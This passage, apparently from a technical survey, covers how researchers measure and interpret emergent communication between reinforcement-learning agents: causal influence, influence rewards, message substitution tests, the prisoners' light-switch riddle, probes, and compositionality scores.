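| Sends its digit | Chooses 2 if the bit matches its own digit, otherwise 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Sends its digit, which the listener also sees | Ignores the bit and chooses by the digit | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The pair in the third row solves the game, yet its instantaneous coordination is 0. The listener's action changes whenever the bit changes, but the direction of the change depends on the listener's own digit, so the two effects cancel out over many episodes. Lowe and colleagues make the same point with a speaker that always announces its move truthfully and a listener that picks the best reply. If the payoffs are random, each action is the best reply to a given announcement equally often.

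In the last row, instantaneous coordination is high although the listener ignores the message, because both agents respond to the same digit. Lowe and colleagues list a positive score on this measure as sufficient evidence of listening, but that holds only if the agents share no observations. *Learning emergent discrete message communication for cooperative reinforcement learning* trains a classifier to predict an agent's action from the messages it received and counts high accuracy as strong listening. This test has the same weakness, because two predators that see the same prey will tend to move in related ways whether or not they read each other's messages.

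Causal influence can also miss positive listening, depending on the choice of p(m). Lowe and colleagues take p(m) from the speaker's policy in the current situation. A speaker with a perfect code always sends the same symbol when the target is red, so p(m) is 1 for that symbol and the formula gives 0, even if any other symbol would have sent the listener elsewhere. Lazaridou and Baroni report that high causal influence is necessary and sufficient for positive listening. This holds only if the calculation includes messages the speaker would not have sent, for example by weighting all symbols equally.

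The basic version also measures only a message's effect on the listener's next action. In the five-step digit game described earlier, the listener uses the first bit several steps after it arrives, so changing that bit may have no effect on the next action. Eccles and colleagues extend the measure by comparing the listener's policy given its full history with its policy given the same history without any messages.

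### The matrix games

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on pairs of agents playing matrix games, in which the two agents' choices pick out a cell in a payoff table. Each agent had its own table, so their interests only partly overlapped, and both could see both tables. In each round, the agents took turns sending one symbol and then acted simultaneously. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, with four, six and ten symbols respectively.

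When the payoff tables stayed the same in every round, no communication developed. Agents with some common interest each settled on a single action, which the other could learn to expect without being told. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random each round to make each agent less certain of what the other would do.

In the 2 × 2 games, the messages predicted the speaker's actions. Speaker consistency averaged 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Context independence, which is high when symbols and concepts match one to one, was 0.408, compared with 0.137 for random messages. A plot of the policies also seemed to show one agent announcing its next move.

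However, the listeners hardly reacted. Causal influence was within 2% of its lowest possible value in 89.3% of the 2 × 2 games, 97.9% of the 4 × 4 games and 99.9% of the 8 × 8 games.

The formula is a mutual information, so its lowest possible value should be 0, but the lowest values in the paper are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols. Weighting all symbols equally and leaving out one factor of p(m) inside the logarithm could produce these values, because it adds exactly ln M for M symbols. If that is what happened, the average influence in the 2 × 2 games was 1.408 − 1.386 = 0.022, which is small compared with the maximum of 0.69 for two actions.

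On the same reading, "within 2% of the floor" allows an influence of up to 0.028 in the 2 × 2 games. A listener would stay within that limit if it chose action 1 with probability 0.61 after half of the symbols and 0.39 after the others. The percentages therefore don't show that messages had no effect, and in about a tenth of the 2 × 2 games their influence was greater than 0.028.

### The scrambled messages

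A second experiment gives clearer evidence. Lowe and colleagues trained new pairs of agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. A speaker's choice of symbol could not influence the other agent, so the speaker gained nothing by tying its symbols to its actions. The table shows speaker consistency, calculated from the original messages, for this experiment and two further variations.

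| Training | 2 × 2 games | 4 × 4 games | 8 × 8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output layer left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for acting and speaking | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference to speaker consistency or to the reward, which was 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones in the 2 × 2 games. The link between messages and actions must therefore have arisen without being useful to the agents.

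The last two rows of the table show how this happens. Each agent had one network that read the payoffs, with separate output layers for actions and messages. To choose actions well, the shared part has to sort situations by which action they call for, and plots of its last layer showed this sorting. The message output reads the same layer, so it tends to give different symbols to situations that call for different actions, even if its own weights are random. When the researchers used separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028 in the 2 × 2 games, but a weaker link between messages and actions remained in the 4 × 4 games.

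A message that accidentally reveals the sender's action could still help the listener. To find out why it didn't, Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict the sender's action with and without the message. The probes did about equally well either way, because the payoff tables already showed what the sender was likely to do.

These games differ greatly from the cooperative tasks in which agents most need messages. The agents' interests partly conflicted, and both agents saw everything, so neither had any private observation to report. The same pattern appeared when agents played repeated games with a memory of the last five rounds and learned by an actor-critic method, but those games had the same payoffs and also gave the agents no private information. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the failure can occur wherever an agent uses shared layers to choose its actions and messages, which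 is a frequent design in reinforcement learning, but they don't claim that the failure is common.

Hu and Krishnamachari's 2026 system has such a design, since one recurrent network produces both the Q-values and the message. To show positive signalling, they compared ten messages sent when an agent first saw the prey with ten sent when no agent had seen it. The messages in the first group were significantly more similar to one another than those in the second. They call this speaker consistency, although it measures the similarity of message vectors, not mutual information. Agents that have just found the prey are in similar internal states, so their messages would probably be similar even if no other agent used them.

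Their evidence of listening is stronger but incomplete. They report that communication raised the reward by 1.44 in the predator task and by 1.00 in a tree-felling task. In one episode they describe, a predator finds the prey at step 9 and broadcasts, and a second predator, which cannot see, turns towards the prey at step 10. Replaying that step with a different message would show whether the broadcast caused the turn.

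### Why switching off the channel can mislead

Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on zeroed messages to test for listening. In this test, a trained team's messages are replaced with zeros to see whether the reward drops. Neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those used in training, so the reward may drop just because a listener that has always received a symbol is now given a row of zeros.

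For example, suppose a listener receives one of three symbols as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), and moves forward if

2m₁ + 2m₂ + 2m₃ − 1 > 0.

The sum is 1 and the listener moves whichever symbol arrives, so the symbols give it no information. But if a researcher sends zeros instead, the sum is −1 and the listener stops. The team's reward collapses, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the agents depended on the content of the messages.

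The formal definition of positive listening has the same problem. It also compares a message with zeros, so this listener satisfies it. Causal influence compares real symbols with each other and correctly gives 0. Eccles and colleagues' method also feeds the listener zeros, but it does so during training, so the listener is familiar with them.

Agents with learned gates have experienced silence in training, but they may have learned to treat it as a message. Switching off the channel could then signal to a car at a junction, for example, that every road is clear.

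A safer way to measure a channel's value is to train a second team without one from the start. To test a team that is already trained, a researcher can replace its messages with others that are familiar to the listener. Eccles and colleagues did this in their treasure hunt, where one agent can see treasure in one of four tunnels and another has to fetch it. After 100 steps, they overrode the channel with a constant symbol, the one that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical run, the second agent then reached that tunnel in an average of 36 steps, compared with 101 when the messages were unchanged. In the best run, the time fell from 85 steps to 41. The test shows both that the agent responds to messages and which tunnel it associates with a given symbol.

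### Swapping messages between episodes

Audits from 2026 use substitution in a more systematic way. They concern language models that exchange internal vectors instead of text, but the method applies to any channel. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, compare the listener's performance with its proper message, with no message and with a message the same speaker produced for a different problem. The swapped message has the right format and roughly the right length, but the wrong content. If R is the average score in each condition, then

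R(proper) − R(none) = [R(swapped) − R(none)] + [R(proper) − R(swapped)].

The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message at all, and the second is the effect of its content. On a set of school mathematics problems, messages lowered one model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point, because receiving a message lowered it by 6.17 points and the content raised it by 5.17. Someone who only compared results with the channel on and off might have concluded that the messages hardly mattered. On harder problems, messages raised the same model's accuracy by 15.00 points, but 8.33 points of that gain remained when the message belonged to another problem.

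Zhang and Emu add a control in which the listener writes the message to itself, using the same amount of computation. If its own message works as well as the speaker's, the team doesn't need a second agent. The control would be pointless in the speaker-listener task, since the listener cannot know the target's colour, but it could be informative where agents' observations overlap.

*Draft-KV* (2026) uses the same kind of swap. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) also changes a single fact that the speaker sees, leaves the listener's input alone and checks whether the listener's answer follows the change. This tests the whole path from the speaker's observation to the listener's action. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) keeps separate counts of the answers that messages corrected and the answers they spoiled. If messages correct ten answers and spoil ten others, average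 accuracy stays the same even though the listener is reacting to them.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) runs two tests on small agents with a learned code. It changes the speaker's state to see whether its usual message changes, and replaces incoming messages with a silence symbol to see whether performance falls. As a control, it pairs agents that did not learn together. The listener then receives ordinary messages in a code it never learned, so if the messages still help, the benefit cannot come from a shared code.

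### Rewarding a speaker for its influence

If influence is a sign of communication, researchers can try to bring about communication by rewarding it. Jaques and colleagues gave each speaker k, in addition to its ordinary reward, an influence reward

cₖ = Σⱼ KL[p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)].

The sum runs over the other agents j. The first distribution describes what agent j is likely to do given its own view sⱼ and the message k sent. The second is j's average response to all the messages k might have sent. KL, the divergence introduced earlier, compares the two. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the message and the listener's action.

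Jaques and colleagues tested this with five agents in two games about collecting apples. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In *Harvest*, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. Each agent is rewarded for its own apples, so it has an incentive to leave the work to others. With a message channel and the influence reward, the group's final reward was 166 in *Cleanup* and 951 in *Harvest*, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents without a channel. Agents with the influence reward also did better for most of training than agents that had a channel but learned messages only from the ordinary reward. In *Cleanup*, the best setting gave no ordinary reward to the part of the network that chooses messages.

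They argue that such influence has to be useful. A listener's moves are trained only on its own ordinary reward, so it can ignore messages and should react only when that helps it collect apples. In support, they found that agents that were influenced more also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest* over 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. But a setting that generally helps agents learn could raise both their reward and their responsiveness, so the correlations don't show that the messages caused the gain.

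Influence was also rare, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of steps. The researchers found high instantaneous coordination only in steps with at least average influence. This is partly a result of how the steps were selected, since the listener's action depended most on the message in those steps.

The gains may not have required the channel. In a version without one, where agents could influence each other only through their actions, the influence reward led to final rewards of 190 and 1,073, both higher than with messages. In one *Cleanup* run, the influential agent moved only when it was going for an apple. Its movements therefore showed a neighbour whether there were apples outside the neighbour's view, much like the breadcrumbs discussed at the start.

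### When the influence reward fails

Eccles and colleagues tried the influence reward in a game where the speaker and listener each see a handwritten digit and the listener has to name the sum. The speaker has 20 symbols. Without communication, the listener can get a reward of at most 0.1. The researchers ran each method 50 times and counted a run as successful if its final reward was above 0.2. The table also shows results from the treasure hunt, where a run was successful if it beat the best of 50 runs without a channel.

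| Extra training goal | Successful runs, digit sums | Successful runs, treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Speaker rewarded for influence | 0% | No significant gain in reward |
| Listening goal | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling goal | 98% | 84% |
| Both goals | 100% | 94% |

An influence reward cannot help a speaker whose listener ignores its messages, because every message then has zero influence. Eccles and colleagues point out that even when the listener responds, the most influential policy sends messages that do not depend on what the speaker sees.

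In the left-right example, when the speaker sends A and B equally often, the influence reward is 0.14 for A and 0.13 for B, whichever direction is correct. If the speaker sends A 90% of the time because left is usually correct, the listener's average response moves closer to its response to A, so the reward for A falls to 0.01 and the reward for B rises to 0.45. The influence reward therefore pushes the speaker to mix its symbols within a single situation, whereas a useful code would use one symbol consistently. Only the ordinary reward, or a listener that learns to ignore useless symbols, can correct this.

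### Goals for speaking and listening

Eccles and colleagues' signalling goal is aimed directly at this problem. Training minimises

L = −E[λH(m) − (H(m | x) − H₀)²],

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is, and x is the speaker's history. The first term encourages the speaker to vary its symbols overall, and the second keeps the randomness of its choice in any one situation near a target, H₀, usually half the maximum. With 20 symbols the maximum is ln 20 = 3.0, so the target is about 1.5. A simpler goal would be to maximise the mutual information between message and history, but this led to poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues suspect that the cause is the gradient, which becomes infinite as the speaker's choice becomes fully predictable.

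The listening goal is

L = −Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|,

where π̄ estimates what the listener would do on average if it didn't know the messages, and x′ is its history with the messages removed.

To see how each goal helps, Eccles and colleagues repeatedly calculated how much reward each agent could gain by using the channel as well as possible while its partner stayed the same. The listener's potential gain is the best reward it could earn with the current speaker's messages minus the best it could earn without them. The speaker's is the reward from the best possible messages minus the reward from random ones. The speaker's potential gain rose first with the listening goal, and the listener's rose first with the signalling goal. Each goal thus gives the other agent something to learn from, whereas the influence reward gives the speaker a goal it may be unable to reach.

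In the treasure hunt, the average final reward rose from 12.45 to 15.14 with both goals, but agents often learned only a crude protocol. In a typical run, the speaker reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, so if it wasn't, its partner had to search the others.

Training on a measure also weakens it as evidence. An agent with a listening goal will probably show high causal influence whether or not the messages help it, so the researcher needs another measure that the listening goal does not directly reward. Eccles and colleagues could use the task reward and the tunnel test. Lowe and colleagues recommend reporting several measures for the same reason.

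### Influence rewards in 2025 and 2026

Influence rewards remain in use. *PIMAEX* (2025) follows Jaques and colleagues in using counterfactual messages to isolate one agent's effect on another. Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, combine an influence goal with a second goal for the message's value to the listener:

ΔQ(m) = maxₐ Q(o, m, a) − maxₐ Q(o, 0, a).

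This goal rewards a message by how much it raises the best return the listener can expect, compared with a message of zeros. A message that changes the listener's action without improving it gets no reward, so this goal is a better target than influence alone. Amoh and colleagues give it ten times the weight of the influence goal.

Removing the value goal lowered performance by 12%. The paper gives this same figure for a simulated hospital and a StarCraft map, and the figures for two other components also match, so it is unclear whether these are separate results.

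The problem of unfamiliar inputs also affects the comparison with zeros. The critic may give zeros a low value because it has rarely seen them, and every message would then look valuable. Another part of the training makes this more likely by penalising the critic whenever it gives a real message and zeros nearly the same value. Comparing each message with one from another episode would show how much of ΔQ comes from the message's content.

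## What the messages mean

If replacing one symbol with another changes what the listener does, the listener is using the symbol, but this alone does not show what the symbol means. To find its meaning, researchers look at the situations in which the speaker sends it and how the listener responds. The situations and responses may not match, because each agent sees only part of the world.

### Four kinds of content

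A message can depend on what the speaker observes, what it is about to do, what it observed earlier, or what the listener should do. For example, if a predator sends symbol 2 when the prey is on its left, the symbol might mean "the prey is on the left", "I am going left", "I last saw the prey on the left" or "approach from the right".

Logs of ordinary episodes often fit several interpretations of a message. If a predator sends symbol 2 when it sees prey on its left, and always moves towards visible prey, the symbol predicts both the prey's position and the predator's next move. To separate the two, a researcher can put a wall on the predator's left so that it has to go up first. If it still sends symbol 2, the symbol follows the prey's position, but if it sends the symbol it normally uses before going up, the symbol follows the move. Hiding the prey shows whether the message depends on memory,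 and moving the partner shows whether it contains an instruction, provided the predator can see the partner.

Some tasks rule out most of these readings. In the speaker-listener task, for example, the speaker has no moves to announce and doesn't know which way the listener should go, so its symbol can only carry the target's colour.

Learned codes can also mix several kinds of content. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained an aerial observer and a ground vehicle together. The observer sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and the vehicle has to drive to the goal. The observer could send 2 bits at a time. Over 25 training runs, its code carried about as much information about the goal's sector (a "lift" of 0.176 in their measure) as about the direction in which the vehicle had to steer (0.167). It carried a little information about distance (0.021) and elapsed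 time (0.011), and no detectable information about whether the vehicle already faced the right way.

Chauhan and Bera had derived that the best message depends on what makes one of the listener's actions better than another, which would favour messages that give a steering direction over messages that give a fixed name for the goal's sector. They consider the mixture consistent with this, but the support is weak. The right steering direction depends partly on the goal's sector, so a code for either would also reveal something about the other.

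### The light-switch riddle

In *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) fully decoded a small protocol. Each day, a warden picks one of n prisoners at random, with repeats allowed, and takes them to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can turn the switch on or off, leave it alone, or announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. A correct announcement earns the team 1, a wrong one earns −1, and either ends the game. If nobody makes an announcement within 4n − 6 days, the reward is 0. The switch is the prisoners' only way to communicate, and its position gives the next visitor a one-bit message.

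For three prisoners, who have six days, the researchers sampled 1,000 episodes from a trained team and summarised its behaviour as a decision tree. The tree corresponds to an optimal strategy. After day 2, "on" means that two prisoners have visited the room and "off" means that one has. This meaning leads to simple rules:

- On day 2, the visitor turns the switch off if they also came on day 1, and on if they did not.
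- From day 3, a visitor who has been there before leaves the switch alone.
- A new visitor who finds the switch off turns it on.
- A new visitor who finds it on announces that everyone has been there.

Suppose the visitors on days 1 to 5 are A, A, B, A and C. On day 2, A leaves the switch off. On day 3, B visits for the first time and turns it on. On day 4, A leaves it on. On day 5, C visits for the first time, finds the switch on and makes the announcement.

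One bit is enough because the third visitor ends the game, so the prisoners never need a signal for three visitors. The switch also isn't needed on day 1, because the visitor on day 2 can work out the count from memory. All three prisoners visit the room within six days in 540 of the 729 possible sequences, or 74%, and the strategy wins in exactly those cases. Simply announcing on the last day would earn 0.48 on average. The team could not beat this simpler strategy when the researchers disabled the switch, but with the switch it did so after about 3,500 episodes of training.

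No prisoner sees the number of visitors, so each has to infer it from the switch position, the day and a memory of their own visits. When the switch is on, a new visitor makes the announcement and a returning visitor does nothing, so "two prisoners have been here" is a better translation of "on" than "make the announcement".

The opposite code, with "on" for one visitor and "off" for two, would work just as well. In the caption of the decision tree, "on" means two, but in the main text, read literally, it means one. Foerster and colleagues later drew a similar tree from 1,000 episodes of a team trained with DIAL.

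With four prisoners, the switch's one bit has to represent three possible counts of visitors. Teams typically used it to distinguish two visitors from three, and most came close to 90% of the best possible score. A fourth prisoner who entered the room always made the announcement, but about 5% of the time someone made it too early. "Three prisoners have been here" is only an approximate translation of this signal.

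### Tables and known codes

The simplest way to read a code is to count how often each message occurs in each situation. For 1,000 episodes of the five-step digit game, Foerster and colleagues charted each bit against the digit the speaker saw, and the binary code could be seen directly in the chart.

A table that compares messages with one fact at a time can miss a code that depends on two facts together. Suppose a speaker sends 1 when exactly one of two doors is open and 0 otherwise, and each door is independently open half the time. A table for either door shows 1 and 0 equally often whether that door is open or closed. The rule appears only in a table that includes both doors, and a table of every combination of ten doors would need 1,024 rows.

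Researchers can also compare the messages with a code known to work. Foerster and colleagues did this with a riddle in which prisoners stand in line, each seeing only the hats in front. Starting from the back, each has to name the colour of their own hat, red or blue, and everyone hears the answers. The best plan is for the first prisoner to answer "blue" if they see an even number of blue hats and "red" if they see an odd number. The others can then work out their own colours from the hats they see and the answers they have heard.

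With three or five prisoners, the first answer matched this code every time. With eight, it matched 79.6% of the time, and with 12 to 20, only 51% to 53%, about what chance would give. Yet these larger teams still scored close to the optimum, so they must have used some other code, which the comparison could not identify. Foerster and colleagues believe that many prisoners' answers, not only the first, carried information about other hats.

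### Probes and things out of sight

When there are too many messages for a table, researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact about the situation from the messages. If it predicts well on messages left out of its training, the messages contain information about that fact.

In foraging games from 2025, probes gave evidence of displacement, linguists' term for referring to things in other places or times. The agents moved on a 5 × 5 grid and had four symbols available by default. In one game, they had to collect high-value items together. In another, items appeared at different times, the agents had to act in the right order, and they could exchange messages only when they were next to each other. Teams trained in groups of three succeeded 97.5% of the time in the second game.

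The researchers trained the probes on 3,500 sequences of messages and tested them on 1,500. The probes did better than chance at predicting where an item was and at which of six possible times it had appeared, so the messages carried information about past events. However, the probes used each agent's whole sequence of messages after the first meeting, so the result does not identify a symbol for "earlier" or "top left". Some of the position information could also come from messages about the agent's own route. The probes' accuracy also does not show that the partner used any of this information.

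The type of probe also affects the result, so a failed probe is only weak evidence that information is missing. The probes did better when the researchers replaced each symbol's number with a vector from a lookup table in the network. The number alone determines the vector, so the vector cannot contain more information. It is just easier for a linear probe to use, because a linear probe given the numbers has to treat symbol 3 as larger than symbol 2.

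The foraging agents could also inform each other without sending messages. On a selection of harder episodes in the first game, agents succeeded 40% of the time when they could neither see each other nor send messages, 60% when they could only see each other, and 85% when they could only send messages. In tasks where agents both see each other and send messages, their movements may carry some of the content, which an analysis of the messages alone would miss.

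### Scores for the structure of a code

Context independence measures whether each concept has its own symbol:

CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(m_c | c) · p(c | m_c).

The sum runs over the |C| concepts c, such as colours, and m_c is the symbol that most strongly indicates c. The first factor is how often the speaker uses that symbol when c is present, and the second is how often c is present when the speaker uses it. A one-to-one code scores 1. If the speaker alternates between two symbols for red but has one each for blue and green, the score is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.83, although the listener can understand every message.

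Topographic similarity measures whether similar situations get similar messages. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) takes the definition from earlier work on the evolution of language. For every pair of situations, the researcher calculates how different the situations are and how different their messages are, and then correlates the two lists of distances. The highest possible score is 1. Two codes for four objects show how it works:

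| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 11 | 11 |
| Red square | 12 | 12 |
| Blue circle | 21 | 22 |
| Blue square | 22 | 21 |

The distance between two objects is the number of properties that differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of symbols that differ. In code A, the two distances are equal for all six pairs of objects, so topographic similarity is 1. In code B it is −0.5, although code B also identifies every object and follows a short rule. The first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, with the two shape symbols swapped for blue objects. If the same symbol in different positions counts as different symbols, context independence is 1 for code A and 0.63 for code B.

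Low scores can therefore mean that a code is random, that it has a separate message for every object, or that its symbols change meaning with context. The scores also depend on the concepts and distances the researcher chooses, and neither score takes the listener into account.

Groups of three foraging agents had an average topographic similarity of 0.31 with 4 symbols, 0.35 with 8, 0.31 with 16 and 0.25 with 32. The score rose with group size up to about six agents, then levelled off. The researchers said these codes had developed properties of human language, including compositionality, the building of messages from reusable parts. Scores around 0.3 support the weaker conclusion that similar items tended to get somewhat similar messages.

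### Extracting rules automatically

Some newer methods try to find the individual parts of messages that carry meaning. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) defines the task as finding the smallest pairs of form and meaning in a collection of messages whose complete meanings are known. For code A, a successful method would pair a 1 in first position with "red" and a 2 in second position with "square". The method uses only the messages and their meanings, without access to the agents.

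Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) use a simpler procedure in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*. They first group the messages by one property of the images they describe, so that, for example, all messages about images with two circles are together. In each group, they find the positions where every message has the same symbol. They treat positions that vary together as a combination, and finally discard positions whose symbol is the same in all groups.

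Vanderplaetse and colleagues tested ASRD on a game in which a speaker describes an image and a listener picks it from a set of candidates. One dataset had drawings of two simple shapes, and the other had photographs of people, animals and round objects. They trained ten speakers on each dataset, with three ways of passing image features to the agents.

| Images and processing | Listener's accuracy | Topographic similarity | Rules per speaker |
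|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, averaged features | 23.5% | 0.13 | 6 |
| Drawings, full features | 36.0% | 0.22 | 8 |
| Drawings, full features with preset weights | 27.4% | 0.24 | 10 |
| Photographs, averaged features | 95.4% | About 0 | 19–24 |
| Photographs, full features | 95.0% | About 0 | 17–25 |
| Photographs, full features with preset weights | 94.1% | About 0 | 12–17 |

For the drawings with averaged features, messages were ten symbols long, but the symbols in seven positions never changed. The other three mostly described the shapes. For instance, they were 10-10-10 when both shapes were filled in but different from each other, although no pattern showed which shape was which. ASRD found no pattern for where the shapes were relative to each other.

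For the photographs, the listeners were right about 95% of the time, but the messages had almost no relation to the listed properties. ASRD still produced more rules for the photographs than for the drawings, so a large number of rules does not show that a code is orderly. In one speaker's code, each rule matched a whole combination of symbols to a single value, such as skateboarding as the activity. The speakers may have described features outside the researchers' list, such as brightness or texture, which would be enough to pick out a photograph.

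ASRD can only find properties listed in advance. Because it requires a symbol to be the same in every message of a group, it misses a symbol that the speaker uses in 95% of messages about circles, and one that can appear in any position. For the drawings, Vanderplaetse and colleagues removed any message that made up less than 15% of the messages for a given combination of shapes, which makes the code look more regular than it is. The rules describe only what speakers send, so someone still has to check how listeners respond.

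### Codes without reusable parts

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that messages can be useful to the agents without being readable to humans. Kottur, Moura and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017). One agent, the answerer, sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. The other, the questioner, has to name two of these properties, and only it knows which two. The agents exchange single symbols over two rounds. The researchers kept a fifth of the 64 possible objects for testing.

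All the teams learned to answer perfectly for the training objects. The table shows how often they named both properties of new objects correctly.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols to identify the whole object. For a red filled triangle, it could send 14 and 31, or 40 and 1. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) explains why such codes fail on new objects. If an agent uses "1" for a solid purple square and "2" for a solid purple circle it has not seen before, its partner cannot tell that "2" also means purple.

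The second team had 12 answer symbols for the 12 property values, so its agents could have used a simple code with one symbol per value, but they did not learn it. The questioner sent all the information about the task in its first symbol. The answerer's two symbols worked only as a pair, and the second had no meaning of its own.

Only the third team learned a code with reusable parts. The questioner had one symbol each for colour, shape and style, and the answerer's symbols had a fixed meaning for each question. Kottur and colleagues changed both the number of symbols and the answerer's memory for this team, so the result does not show which change mattered more. The test set had only about 13 objects.

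In the same year, *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* reported that agents moving around a shared world had developed a basic language with a vocabulary and syntax. The two results are compatible, because agents can develop codes with reusable parts, but high reward alone does not show that they have.

### When the same symbol means different things

In the third team's code, symbol 1 meant "blue" after a question about colour and "triangle" after a question about shape. The symbol would look ambiguous in a table that ignored the question, but the questioner always knew which meaning applied. *Emergent Language*, a review of 181 publications by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), explains that linguists call literal meaning semantics and the part of meaning that comes from context pragmatics. To read a learned code, a researcher may need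 to record the previous message, the time step and the listener's situation along with each symbol.

A symbol can also change meaning from one training run to another. If two teams' codes differ only in which symbol stands for red and which for blue, a researcher can translate between them by swapping the labels.

Runs can also differ in more than which symbol they use for each meaning. When Chauhan and Bera paired observers and vehicles from different runs, the success rate fell from 0.980 to 0.144. Relabelling the symbols as well as they could recovered 17% of the loss, raising the success rate to roughly 0.29. A control with shuffled data recovered 9%, so part of the gain may not reflect shared meaning. A decoder that predicted the goal's sector from the code was right 53.5% of the time within its own run, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. On other runs it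 was right 27.1% of the time, or 41.6% after relabelling. The runs seem to have divided up the situations differently, as if one code had a word for "north" and another had a word for "turn left".

Even within one team, a symbol's meaning can depend on who sends it. In the first foraging game, pairs of agents succeeded 98.7% of the time, but an agent playing with an exact copy of itself succeeded only 6.5% of the time. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's code, which differed from its own. In groups of three, where every agent had to work with two others, agents used more similar messages and succeeded 94.4% of the time with their own copies.

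In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found the same split in a much simpler game. The sender sees a red or green state, and the receiver chooses between two actions without seeing the state. The agents take turns in both roles and learn from tables of past rewards instead of neural networks. All 1,000 pairs ended up earning essentially the full reward, even though many did not share a code. In about 40% of pairs, both agents used the signals in the same way, but in another 40% they used them in opposite ways. For example, agent A might send signal 1 for red while agent B sends signal 2. Each responds correctly to the other, but would choose the wrong action if it received its own signal.

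### Information that no listener uses

Suppose a speaker sends two numbers, one for the target's colour and one that rises slowly during the episode. A probe could predict the time step perfectly from the second number. But if the listener's network gives that number a weight of zero, it has no effect on what the listener does, so conveying the time step is not one of the message's functions for the team.

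The vehicle may use the small amount of information about elapsed time in Chauhan and Bera's code, or that information may only reflect the observer's tendency to send different symbols as the vehicle gets closer to the goal. To find out, a researcher can change only the part of the message that the probe relies on and run the listener again. If the message is a vector, the researcher moves it in the direction that changes the probe's prediction and keeps the rest the same. With discrete symbols, the test requires two symbols that differ only in the probed fact, and such a pair may not exist. A causal influence score for the whole message does not show which piece of information causes the response.

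### Inspecting a speaker-listener pair

The speaker-listener task is small enough to work through these steps in full. Suppose a researcher has a trained pair and wants to know what symbol 1 means. The speaker has only three possible observations, so the researcher can feed each one to its network and record the probability of each symbol. In this invented example, the speaker sends symbol 1 for a red target, 2 for blue and 3 for green, each at least 97% of the time.

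An observer can also infer what a message means from the listener's moves. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) uses a similar task on a grid, where the speaker sees the goal and sends four bits. If the listener receives 0011 and then moves right, right and up, an observer can rule out every goal for which these moves would be a detour. Each further episode with the same message narrows the possibilities. This assumes that the listener moves optimally, so a poorly trained one could mislead the observer.

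Suppose the listener in the speaker-listener pair usually goes left after symbol 1, but the red landmark is also on the left in most logged episodes. The researcher can move the landmark to the right and send symbol 1 again. If the listener now goes right, the symbol directs it to a landmark rather than in a fixed direction.

In the maintained version of the task, the listener never sees the landmarks' colours, so a researcher cannot repaint a landmark to test whether a message means "go to the red landmark" or "go to the first landmark". A good translation of the message is "the target is red" for the speaker and "go to the first landmark" for the listener. The message works for both agents because the red landmark always comes first in the listener's input.

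The last step is to replace the message. The researcher runs 100 layouts with a red target, each twice from the same starting position. In the first run, the listener receives the speaker's own symbol. In the second, the researcher replaces it at every step with symbol 2, which the listener received in training. Suppose the listener ends up nearest the red landmark in 96 of the first runs and nearest the blue one in 95 of the second. The target was red throughout and only the symbol changed, so the symbol must have caused the listener to go to the blue landmark. If the researcher switches from symbol 1 to symbol 2 halfway through an episode, a listener without memory should turn towards the blue landmark as soon as the new symbol arrives.

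## Making messages readable to people

Researchers usually have to decode each trained team's messages separately, because a code learned in one training run rarely works in another. They can instead train agents to send messages that people understand from the start. A message is readable if a person can say what it means, and faithful if the receiving agent acts on that meaning.

A message that people can read is not necessarily one that the listener uses, and vice versa. A speaker could send the word "red" together with a number, and the listener could ignore the word and act on the number alone. In the larger teams in the hat riddle, the prisoners used one another's answers, but Foerster and colleagues could not read the code.

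### Symbols whose form hints at their meaning

A discrete symbol is usually represented as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1. These vectors are all equally far apart, so knowing what two symbols mean doesn't help a person work out a third.

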